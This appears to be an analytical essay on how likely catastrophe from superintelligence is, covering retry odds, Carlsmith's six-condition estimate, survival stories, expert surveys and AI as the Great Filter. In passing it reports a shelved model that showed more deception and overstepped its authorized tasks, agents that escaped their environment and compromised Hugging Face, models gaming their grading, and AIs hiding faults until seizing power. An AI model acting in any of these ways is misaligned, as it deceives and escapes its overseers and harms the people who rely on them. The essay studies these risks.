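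The comparison with the aristocracy works only if whoever gains power matters morally and will use it at least as well as those who lose it. Aristocrats lost power to other people, who could enjoy the benefits, whereas an AI might use its power for something that nobody values. Sharma and colleagues also hold that people have to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgment for theirs may disempower them even if it means well.

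The comfort might not last either. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* considers it unlikely that humans would survive for long once AI systems controlled the future and a growing share of its resources. That is too pessimistic if the systems care even slightly about people, since keeping people alive would take so little of those resources. But if that concern faded or took a form people hated, they would lack the influence to correct the systems.

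Sienicki and Sienicki accept that calling the loss of control existential involves a moral judgment about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Someone who cares only about health and happiness could reasonably call a well-run future without human control a success, though it would still not count as compatibility.

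## From "difficult" to "typical"

Humans could fail at compatibility by dying out or by losing control, but these possibilities do not make failure typical. Landing an airliner is also difficult, and nearly every landing succeeds. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that research on the flaws of AI systems can show that a particular failure is possible without showing how probable extinction or permanent disempowerment is.

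Calling failure "typical" could mean any of these:

- **Failure by default.** It happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it.
- **Probable failure for us.** It is more likely than not, given the efforts people will actually make.
- **Failure as the usual fate.** It happens to most civilizations that build superintelligence.

Arguments about goals mostly support the claim that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe if no one took precautions. If training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend, and most goals require resources, a superintelligence built without precautions will probably come into conflict with people. But catastrophe may still not be the typical outcome, because developers may take precautions, just as most bridges stand because engineers maintain them.

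In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc doubts that catastrophe is even the default outcome, pointing out that nation-states have conflicting goals and seek power, yet have not destroyed humanity. To get from conflict to destruction, one would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, seizing power at humanity's expense is the best way for an AI to achieve them fully. The comparison with states is weaker than it looks because states of similar strength deter one another, and humans might not be able to deter a superintelligence.

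To conclude that we will probably fail, we need a further reason to expect our precautions to fall short. The reasons usually given are competition and lack of time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed that July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Showing that failure is typical requires reasons that apply to any builder of superintelligence. Landry and Ellen's claim that self-sufficient machinery always escapes control would qualify if someone proved it. Competition might qualify if intelligent species generally divide into rival groups. Yudkowsky's forecast does not qualify, because it concerns people using present methods.

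### One attempt or many

Suppose each attempt to build an aligned superintelligence succeeds with probability *p*, and people survive the failures and can try again. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.2, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, but five attempts give about a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. Failure is therefore the likely result of one attempt but not of five, even though the task is equally difficult in both cases.

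More developers can also raise the risk. If ten of them each build a superintelligence and any single failure would be fatal, all ten have to succeed. Even if each has a 90% chance of succeeding, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Both results assume that the attempts are independent. If every developer used the same method, and it either worked for all of them or for none, the results would be very different.

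| What humans need | Independent attempts | Attempts that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One success in five, each with a 20% chance | 67% | 20% |
| Ten successes in ten, each with a 90% chance | 35% | 90% |

Shared methods therefore lower the odds of a good outcome if one success is enough and the failures are survivable, but raise them if a single failure is fatal. Real attempts would probably be partly correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole approach is hopeless, and that otherwise each attempt independently has a 40% chance of success. A single attempt still succeeds 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 46%, compared with 67% if the attempts were fully independent.

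Ten successes are necessary only if no early success protects everyone else. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that a weak system could not provide this protection. He expects that within two years of one developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Someone would have to use an aligned AI to stop them. His deliberately extreme example is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. A system able to do that would be very dangerous if its alignment failed.

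Governments could instead try to stop the other developers by treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips and limit the scale of training. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. A treaty like this would make failure less likely without making alignment easier, so the probability of failure depends on more than the technical difficulty of alignment.

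### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks people will get only one chance to align a dangerously capable AI. They can survive the failures of weaker systems and learn from them, but above some level of ability a misaligned system could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the failure. He calls the first use of a system above this level the "first critical try" and attributes most of the danger to it. With unlimited retries, he thinks people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

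He argues that earlier experience might not be enough, partly because developers cannot train a system in the situations that matter most, where a misaligned one would kill them. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behavior carrying over to dangerous ones.

Some problems may also be absent from weaker systems. For instance, only a fairly capable AI can deliberately deceive its developers. If deception emerges about midway through the sequence of a superintelligence's alignment problems, around half of them will first appear when the system may already be hiding its faults. Researchers can try to produce such problems early in the laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps, but only if researchers foresee the right problems, reproduce them faithfully and find solutions that still work on a much stronger system.

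The main reply is that enough of the lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) finds it plausible that AI failures will gradually get worse while people still manage to contain them. An AI might steal money or seize control of infrastructure, and people might respond with product recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and people have refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

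Carlsmith also describes how this process could fail. AI abilities might grow too quickly for people to respond. Safe methods might be so expensive or restrictive that careful developers fall behind. A misaligned system might behave well for years after its release because seizing power is not yet worth the risk.

There has to be a first time that people run a system able to defeat them, so the dispute is over how unfamiliar its problems will be. Suppose the system raises 20 problems, any of which is fatal if unsolved. Developers have a 99% chance of solving each problem they have already met and an 80% chance of solving each new one. Their chance of solving all 20 is about 10% if ten are new and about 53% if only two are. Gradual progress helps because it lets people meet more of the problems while mistakes are still survivable.

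### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

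People who expect lessons to carry over think the process worked as it should, because the tests found a serious fault before release and the company gave up a planned product as a result. Yudkowsky's side takes it to show that a leading developer using its best methods still got a deceptive model, and that the tests could catch it only because it was not good enough at deception.

The case is therefore weak evidence about superintelligence unless we know how well the tests would work on a more capable model. Suppose 30% of new models are seriously misaligned, and the tests catch 80% of those and pass all the others. A model that passes then has about an 8% chance of being misaligned. If a more capable generation fools the tests so often that they catch only 10% of misaligned models, that chance rises to about 28%, barely below the 30% chance before testing.

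Another incident in 2026 went further before anyone stopped it. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI paused some of its development work. People survived the failure and responded to it, which supports Carlsmith. But containment still failed, and a pause at one company does not bind its rivals.

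### Multiplying the conditions for disaster

Carlsmith estimated the risk by listing six conditions that would together lead to catastrophe by 2070, then assigning each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The conditions concern AI systems that can plan, understand how to gain power over people, and outperform the best humans at important tasks such as science or hacking.

| Condition | Probability |
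|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power against people's wishes than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% |
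| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of these conditions gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. AI systems that plan and act over long tasks now exist, and companies compete to improve them, so the conditions about feasibility and incentives seem almost certain to be met. Setting both to 100% and keeping the other probabilities the same gives about 10%.

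Multiplying the probabilities in a list like this tends to produce a low estimate. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra condition lowers the product. They may also fail to imagine a world where the earlier conditions held. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, those precautions would probably be worse than people now assume, and a complete loss of control would be more likely.

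Catastrophe could also happen without all six conditions. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for instance, without a strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) deals with part of this problem by adding separate paths. In its model, a takeover ends in disaster if the AI is not well aligned, or if it is aligned but does not accept correction. If a takeover is 40% likely, misalignment is 30% likely, and an aligned AI has a 20% chance of refusing correction, the path through misalignment contributes 12% and the other path adds 5.6%.

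Carlsmith tried to check for such biases by restating the argument with only three conditions and by asking for the chance that things go well. The estimates stayed the same, but Carlsmith had deliberately kept them consistent, so this was not an independent test. Low and high values for the six conditions gave a chance of catastrophe from about 1% to 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on mood and which considerations came to mind.

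### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question around and ask what would have to go right. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau).
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so (a cultural plateau).
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity (alignment).
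- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it (oversight).

Disaster requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of their probabilities of failing, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues work through several sets of numbers.

| Chance that each story succeeds, in the order above | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
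| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

They consider a 90% chance for every story unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight together have to succeed at least 75% of the time to keep the risk below 5%.

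The same skepticism leads to opposite results under the two methods. Suppose someone distrusts all speculation about the future and gives every claim only a 20% chance. Carlsmith's six conditions would then give a 0.0064% chance of disaster (0.2⁶), while the four survival stories, each with an 80% chance of failing, would give about 41% (0.8⁴). A skeptic who doubts stories of disaster must be equally willing to doubt stories of survival. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes the change as a reversal of the starting assumption, so that humanity is doomed unless something saves it. Neither this assumption nor the one it replaces is evidence about what will happen.

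The estimates also measure different things. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count AI systems gaining political control if people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives, though that would be a failure of compatibility.

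The long period matters because small risks add up. If AI had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be about 37%, and the chance of surviving 3,000 would be about 5%. Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to keep creating periods when safety measures lag behind the dangers. But if the annual risk began at 1% and halved every year, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98%. Their pessimism about oversight therefore depends on the danger recurring. It might not recur if AI progress eventually slowed or an aligned system took over prevention.

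Cappelen and colleagues' analysis also implies, uncomfortably, that preventing serious accidents can remove warnings that would make a ban on AI development more likely. They imagine a safety measure that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nobody is hurt, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. They do not recommend letting accidents happen, but they want people to prepare to turn any accident or near miss into effective rules. The GPT-6.1 Astra case could serve as such a near miss, since it revealed a problem without a disaster.

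Leonard Dung worries that a list of survival stories will leave some out, such as one in which many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned, prevent one another from taking over. Missing survival stories make the risk look too high, while missing routes to disaster make it look too low, so Dung suggests using the survival method for an upper bound and the traditional method for a lower bound. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Both bounds still depend on guesses, and bad guesses would make them unreliable.

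In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their result is an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare their reasoning to predicting whether a friend will miss a party. If you have thought of illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter, you have probably covered most of the likely reasons.

Cappelen and colleagues also offer a simple model of a world with many AI systems. If a single superintelligence has a 20% chance of being aligned, humanity has a 20% chance of survival. If there are many systems, 20% of them are aligned and they all bargain peacefully, humanity survives with about 20% of the resources. Having many developers looks safer in this model, but more dangerous in the calculation where ten developers must all succeed. The results differ because that calculation assumes one misaligned system can destroy humanity even when aligned ones exist.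 Cappelen and colleagues add that the systems might fight, and that aligned ones might be weaker because of their restraints.

The four ways to survive may also fail for the same reason. Reckless governments, for example, might neither ban dangerous research nor oversee it properly. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even someone with no idea how reliable the four ways are should expect a higher risk than the simple calculation gives, because of how the four relate to one another. To illustrate, suppose that for each way, every chance of failure between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the four chances are unrelated, the expected chance that all four ways fail is (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. If the four chances are all the same unknown number *q*, the expected chance is the average of *q*⁴, which is 20%.

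### Surveys and forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with members of the public and people with strong forecasting records. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), one of the newest surveys of expert opinion, gives the results for May 19 to June 10. The experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year span, under each of two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

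| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A takeover that killed few people would not count, so these figures could be much lower than the risk of losing control. The panel's median expert also gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Most of the experts therefore expect a serious accident that humanity survives, which Carlsmith's account of learning from failure depends on. Some forecasters thought such warnings would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

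Older surveys asked about extinction more directly. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four versions of the question. The median answer was a 5% chance of something like human extinction in three versions and 10% in the fourth. According to Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

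The wording may have influenced the answers. One version asked about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent who expected people to live comfortably without power would give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers showed little sign of fixation on existential threats. The two results are compatible, since a researcher might put extinction at 5% and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

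Support for slowing AI development is also a poor measure of how likely researchers think failure is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favor this even if they thought the chance of extinction was only 5%.

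Several prominent people give higher estimates than the median researcher. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% (Slashdot, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance of extinction and called it "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Scher and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, which need not mean extinction.

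Christiano gave a more urgent warning in November 2026, when he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...", November 2026). His reason was that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He did not give a probability, and his warning was about takeover. His earlier estimate left about an even chance that a takeover would not involve billions of deaths.

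Most of these estimates are far below 50%, so they do not support the claim that we will probably fail. MIRI's leaders hold that view, but they are unusual even among people who take the danger seriously. The low estimates are still consistent with failure being the default outcome, because forecasters may expect people to take precautions against it. A 10% chance of extinction would also be an enormous risk by the standards of any other industry.

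### Why no base rate exists

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the base rate, which is the share of similar houses that burned down in the past. Calculating a base rate for catastrophe from superintelligence would require a set of civilizations that had built it and whose fates were known, and we don't have even one such case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of existential risk from AI therefore rest on theory and personal judgment, with no standard method for calculating them.

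Forecasters can estimate the risk using a base rate from events that seem similar, but the estimate depends on which events they choose. Past technologies suggest a low risk because none has killed everyone, while the many species that died out after the more intelligent *Homo sapiens* arrived in their territory suggest a high one. Superintelligence resembles both cases in some ways, and we have no data to determine which resemblance matters more.

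Even a reliable forecast for humanity would not show how often other civilizations fail. Suppose someone is 60% confident that humans will fail. If the uncertainty is about whether alignment is possible at all, the answer is the same for every species, so there is a 60% chance that nearly all fail and a 40% chance that nearly all succeed. If it is about luck, and other species face similar odds, about 60% of them would fail. If it is about how reckless human companies and governments are, most other species might succeed.

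## Whether AI could be the Great Filter

Some writers think the lack of any sign of other civilizations is evidence for the fifth step, the claim that others who build superintelligence meet the same fate. They argue that if superintelligence destroys nearly every species that builds it, we should expect to see no sign of others.

### The silent sky

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos where all the extraterrestrials were. Our galaxy contains hundreds of billions of stars, so even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilizations. The Fermi paradox is that astronomers have found no sign of any others.

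Distance does not resolve the Fermi paradox, because the galaxy is so old. As Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts, Michael Hart pointed out in 1975 that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the whole galaxy in 650,000 to two million years. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, and a civilization that arose only a few million years before ours would have had time to get here.

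Astronomers have also looked for large-scale engineering much farther away. A civilization that captured most of its star's light, using what is called a Dyson sphere, would have to release the energy as heat, so the star would glow in the infrared. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) lists several searches for Dyson spheres, none of which found one. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none where a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight.

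*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to life that spreads visibly through the universe. They are a suitable star system, the first reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals, our present stage, and a "colonization explosion." Nothing we can see has completed all nine, so Hanson concludes that at least one step must be far less likely than it looks. He calls the combined obstacle the Great Filter.

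If the improbable step is an early one, such as the origin of life, humans are already past it. If it is the last one, nearly every civilization that reaches our stage fails to expand, and we should expect to fail too. Hanson considers evidence of aliens bad news because the easier it was for life to get as far as we have, the more of the filter must lie ahead.

A late filter has to be extraordinarily reliable to explain the silence on its own. Suppose 1,000 civilizations in our galaxy have reached our stage and 99% destroyed themselves. Ten would have survived, and any one could have settled the galaxy. Asteroid strikes and ordinary wars are poor candidates because some civilizations would survive them by luck. Superintelligence looks like a better candidate because every technological species might eventually build it, and it might be equally dangerous to all of them.

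### Garrett's model

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, developed the best-known version of this idea. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) argues that AI is mostly a problem of computation and advances quickly, while settling other planets requires a great deal of energy, new materials and ways to keep people alive in harsh environments. Superintelligence could therefore arrive within decades, but a self-sustaining settlement on another planet might take centuries. Garrett expects other species to develop the two technologies in the same order, so that AI destroys them while they still live on one planet. On this view, a typical civilization can send and receive radio signals for only 100 to 200 years.

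Garrett puts that figure into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations in the galaxy are transmitting at any one time:

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*ₜ × *L*

*R* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*ₚ the fraction with planets, and *n*ₑ the number of suitable planets around each of those. The next three terms are the fractions of suitable planets on which life appears, intelligence evolves and an advanced technical civilization follows. *L* is how long such a civilization lasts, in years. Garrett takes the three astronomical terms to multiply to about 0.1. Astronomers often assume that the other three also multiply to about 0.1, which gives

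*N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*

If *L* is 100 to 200 years, only one or two civilizations are transmitting in the galaxy. Today's radio telescopes cover a small patch of sky at a time, so they would probably miss the signals.

The result depends on nearly every species following the same path, because *L* is an average that a few long-lived exceptions can dominate. If 1% of civilizations avoided the catastrophe and went on transmitting for 10 million years, the average would be about 100,000 years, and *N* would be about 1,000. Garrett's only example of a technological species is humanity, whose outcome is not yet known. Another species might live on a planet with weaker gravity and a habitable moon, or might have a single government that could delay developing AI.

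It is also doubtful that other planets would be safe. Garrett argues that if one settlement fell to a misaligned AI, the others could survive and learn from its mistake. This is true of some disasters, such as an engineered virus or a nuclear war started by AI-controlled weapons. But a superintelligence could send machines after the settlers, and a radio signal takes less than half an hour to reach Mars. Settlement would protect people only from an AI that could kill everyone on its home planet but was unable to reach the next one or had no interest in doing so.

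Garrett acknowledges that the biological fractions are optimistic and that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the fractions multiplied to one in a billion instead of one in ten, the expected number of transmitting civilizations would be about 0.001 even if each lasted 10 million years. Rare life would then explain the radio silence without a catastrophe. Garrett's calculation shows that short-lived civilizations are consistent with the silence if life is common, but the silence is no reason to prefer that explanation over rare life.

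The optimistic fractions also imply that a new civilization appears in the galaxy every 100 years. If that rate had held for five billion years, 50 million civilizations would have come and gone. If each had even a one-in-a-million chance of producing something that spread between the stars, about 50 would have done so. Short lives can explain why we hear no transmissions today, but not why nothing these civilizations built ever reached us.

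### An AI that expands would be visible

Hanson made the main objection to AI as a filter in 2010. After listing disasters that might await civilizations like ours, he added that the disaster could not be an unfriendly superintelligence, "because that should be visible." If an AI killed its makers and then spread through space, its star system would still have passed every step of the filter, because it would have produced the kind of expansion that astronomers have failed to find.

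Katja Grace had already made this argument in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. Grace reasons that if an AI from Earth goes on to reshape the reachable universe, then we are the first civilization in our part of it to reach this position, because an earlier AI would have reshaped it already. The whole filter must then lie behind us. The Self-Indication Assumption (the "SIA" of the title), a rule for reasoning from one's own existence, strengthens this conclusion, but the point about visibility doesn't need it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Great Filter*, which credits Grace with the idea, people often overlook it, including Bostrom, who had listed AI among the candidate filters.

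Gregory Lewis developed Hanson's remark in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, and republished it in 2015 with the abbreviation spelled out, as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. Lewis observes that two common worries are in tension. The more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should fear an expanding AI, because none of the civilizations that the filter stopped produced one. And someone who is confident that an expanding AI is the main danger should conclude that few civilizations have got as far as ours. A commenter on the post reported that staff at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had always believed that unfriendly AI makes the silence harder to explain.

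Garrett's own paper strengthens the objection. He writes that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy despite long journeys and harsh conditions. He takes the absence of any such civilization as further support for a filter. But if machines travel between stars more easily than living things do, a superintelligence that outlived its makers would be the kind of civilization we were most likely to see. Garrett's explanation therefore requires the AI to perish too, and he does mention calamities that end both the biological civilization and its machines.

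The assumption that humans are typical can support opposite conclusions. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, uses it to argue that AI may be what stops civilizations everywhere. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* uses it to argue that resource-hungry AI is unlikely to destroy us, since it would have destroyed other civilizations first and we would see the results. The two disagree about whether the AI would spread.

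### Whether makers usually perish

The visibility objection shows that an expanding AI cannot explain the silence, but it doesn't show that such AIs seldom kill their makers. Perhaps almost no planet ever produces a technological species, and nine-tenths of the species that do arise are killed by their own AI. In that case AI would not be the Great Filter, because almost all planets would have been filtered out billions of years earlier, but catastrophe would still be the usual outcome for civilizations that build superintelligence.

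A small model shows when the silence bears on this. Suppose *n* civilizations have built superintelligence, early enough and near enough for us to notice any expansion that followed. Let *f* be the share that their AI destroys, *e* the chance that such an AI then expands visibly, and *s* the chance that a surviving civilization does. If the civilizations are independent, then

P(silence) = (1 − *f* × *e* − (1 − *f*) × *s*)ⁿ

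The table takes *n* to be ten.

| Who expands | Chance of silence if AI destroys 90% | Chance of silence if AI destroys 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Killer AIs and survivors equally (*e* = *s* = 50%) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mostly killer AIs (*e* = 90%, *s* = 10%) | 1 in 28 million | 14% |
| Mostly survivors (*e* = 10%, *s* = 90%) | 14% | 1 in 28 million |

The silence is evidence against frequent destruction only if killer AIs are more likely to expand than survivors are, and it is evidence for frequent destruction if survivors are more likely to expand. If the two are equally likely to expand, *f* drops out of the formula. This is quite plausible, because survivors would have an aligned superintelligence to help them and would be just as able to reach the stars. If *n* is zero, silence is certain whatever the value of *f*.

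Anyone who uses the empty sky as evidence for or against the fifth step therefore has to assume that many civilizations have come this far. To refute the step, they also have to assume that killer AIs expand and survivors mostly stay at home. To support it, they have to assume the reverse.

### AIs that die with their makers

AI could still be the Great Filter if it never outlasts its makers by much. Garrett's example is a nuclear war that begins because AI systems make military decisions too fast for anyone to stop them. The AI need not be superintelligent, and the war destroys the power stations and factories it depends on.

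This could easily happen to some civilizations, but a filter has to stop practically all of them, and a more capable AI would be harder to eliminate in this way. As the RAND researchers and others have argued about Earth, a system that depends on people for maintenance has good reason to keep them alive until it can manage without them. The explanation works best for AI that is powerful enough to start a catastrophe but not clever enough to avoid one. Practically every species would have to destroy itself before any of its AI systems got past that stage.

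The destruction would also have to be permanent. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Two Types of Future Filters* points out that a disaster may only delay expansion. Earth should be able to support life for about another 1.5 billion years. Even a war that killed most animals would leave complex cells and sexual reproduction intact, and Hanson thinks something as advanced as humans would probably evolve again in the time left. A planet might therefore get several chances to produce a civilization that expands, and all of them would have to fail for the planet to stay silent.

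Hanson is about as worried that a world government might prevent anyone from leaving its star system, for fear that distant colonies would escape its control and grow stronger than it. Such a ban would be a true filter if it lasted as long as life did, but Hanson doubts that any government could enforce one for that long. A superintelligence in complete control of its planet might be able to, so an AI that stays in its star system is a more serious candidate for the Great Filter than an AI that dies.

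### AIs with no wish to expand

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in 2026 that AI might remove civilizations' desire to colonize the galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reports that Popov expects civilizations to become too complicated for their members to run, leading them to hand more large decisions to AI. If they had wanted to spread through the galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI would see no point in it. Universe Today also lists conquest among the motives Popov thinks such an AI would reject.

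Martin Rees and Mario Livio reach a similar view for a different reason. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes their 2024 argument that evolution after humans will not involve natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all." The essay disputes this, and Hendrycks would too, because he expects natural selection to also act on competing AI systems.

Popov's argument is also hard to reconcile with the orthogonality thesis, because being rational doesn't give a system any particular goal. A rational AI that wanted only to keep one small machine running might never expand into space, but one that wanted as many paperclips as possible would want other stars even if it cared nothing for prestige or romance.

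Ivliev adds that even modest goals can justify some expansion. Let *p* be the chance that a single disaster destroys everything in the home system, *V* the value that the civilization places on surviving it, and *c* what it would have to give up to put a backup somewhere else. A backup is worthwhile if

*p* × *V* > *c*

Ivliev calculates that sending a 10-kilogram probe to another star at 1% of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which humanity uses in a little over two seconds. For any civilization with industry in space, *c* would be tiny, so even a slight risk at home would make the probe worth sending.

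The inequality leaves out the danger that worried Hanson's world government, which is that a probe able to copy itself and think for itself might develop different goals over a million years and come back as a rival. A cautious AI could reasonably decide that staying in one place was safer than settling a second. But it would also have to consider that another civilization might expand and arrive later with the resources of a thousand stars.

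This explanation works only if all of these AIs choose to stay at home. If 10,000 civilizations in our galaxy had built a superintelligence and each had a 99.9% chance of staying at home for good, we would expect ten to have left. The chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) proposes that exponential growth may be impossible to sustain, so civilizations that attempt it collapse and the rest grow slowly or not at all. This could explain why nobody has filled the galaxy at top speed, but it does less to explain why no slow, careful civilization has got here in ten billion years.

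Another proposal is that AI has spread everywhere but takes no interest in us. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) reports simulations of the Drake equation in which artificial intelligence exists in the Milky Way in most runs. The paper suggests that such an intelligence would ignore a species like ours because it would see us as neither a threat nor a resource. That might explain the lack of messages, but it doesn't explain untouched stars and asteroids unless the AI also has little use for energy and matter.

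The case for expecting catastrophe relies on AI having a use for the resources its makers depend on. Instrumental convergence and substrate-needs convergence both give reasons to think that other civilizations would fail as we might, but they also imply that the machines would expand beyond their home planet. An AI content with its home system would explain much better why we see no signs of other civilizations, but it is also less likely to have needed its makers' land. Anyone who argues that AI is the Great Filter has to explain why it would take everything on one planet and nothing beyond it.

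### AIs that expand quietly

Ivliev himself proposes that expansion would be hard to see. He defines a threshold, "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry," at which AI can design, run, repair and extend industry beyond the home planet without regular help from living beings. His rough guess is that humanity might reach it in 50 to 200 years. A civilization past this threshold could send one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough for each of the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light-years. If each probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

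He expects these probes to be small, to stay dormant most of the time and to signal rarely. A rational AI would limit copying and check it closely, since it would regard uncontrolled copying as a serious risk. The probes would not dim stars or make galaxies glow with waste heat, so the infrared surveys have ruled out only the most conspicuous kind of civilization.

We could also have missed quiet probes in our solar system, because hardly anyone has looked for them. Ellery argues that traces of mining on asteroids would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes. The Moon would be a better place to search, because it would make a good base for manufacturing. A nuclear reactor built from lunar materials would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which instruments could detect.

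Ivliev still thinks it more likely that no civilization in our region ever crossed the threshold than that the galaxy is full of hidden machines. If an old civilization had begun expanding, even quietly, it should have left something here by now. Other explanations require every civilization to hide, hold back or spread very thinly. He places the filter before the threshold and accepts that AI may destroy some civilizations before they reach it. The original objection still stands, because an AI that had killed its makers and kept its factories running would be well on its way to crossing the threshold.

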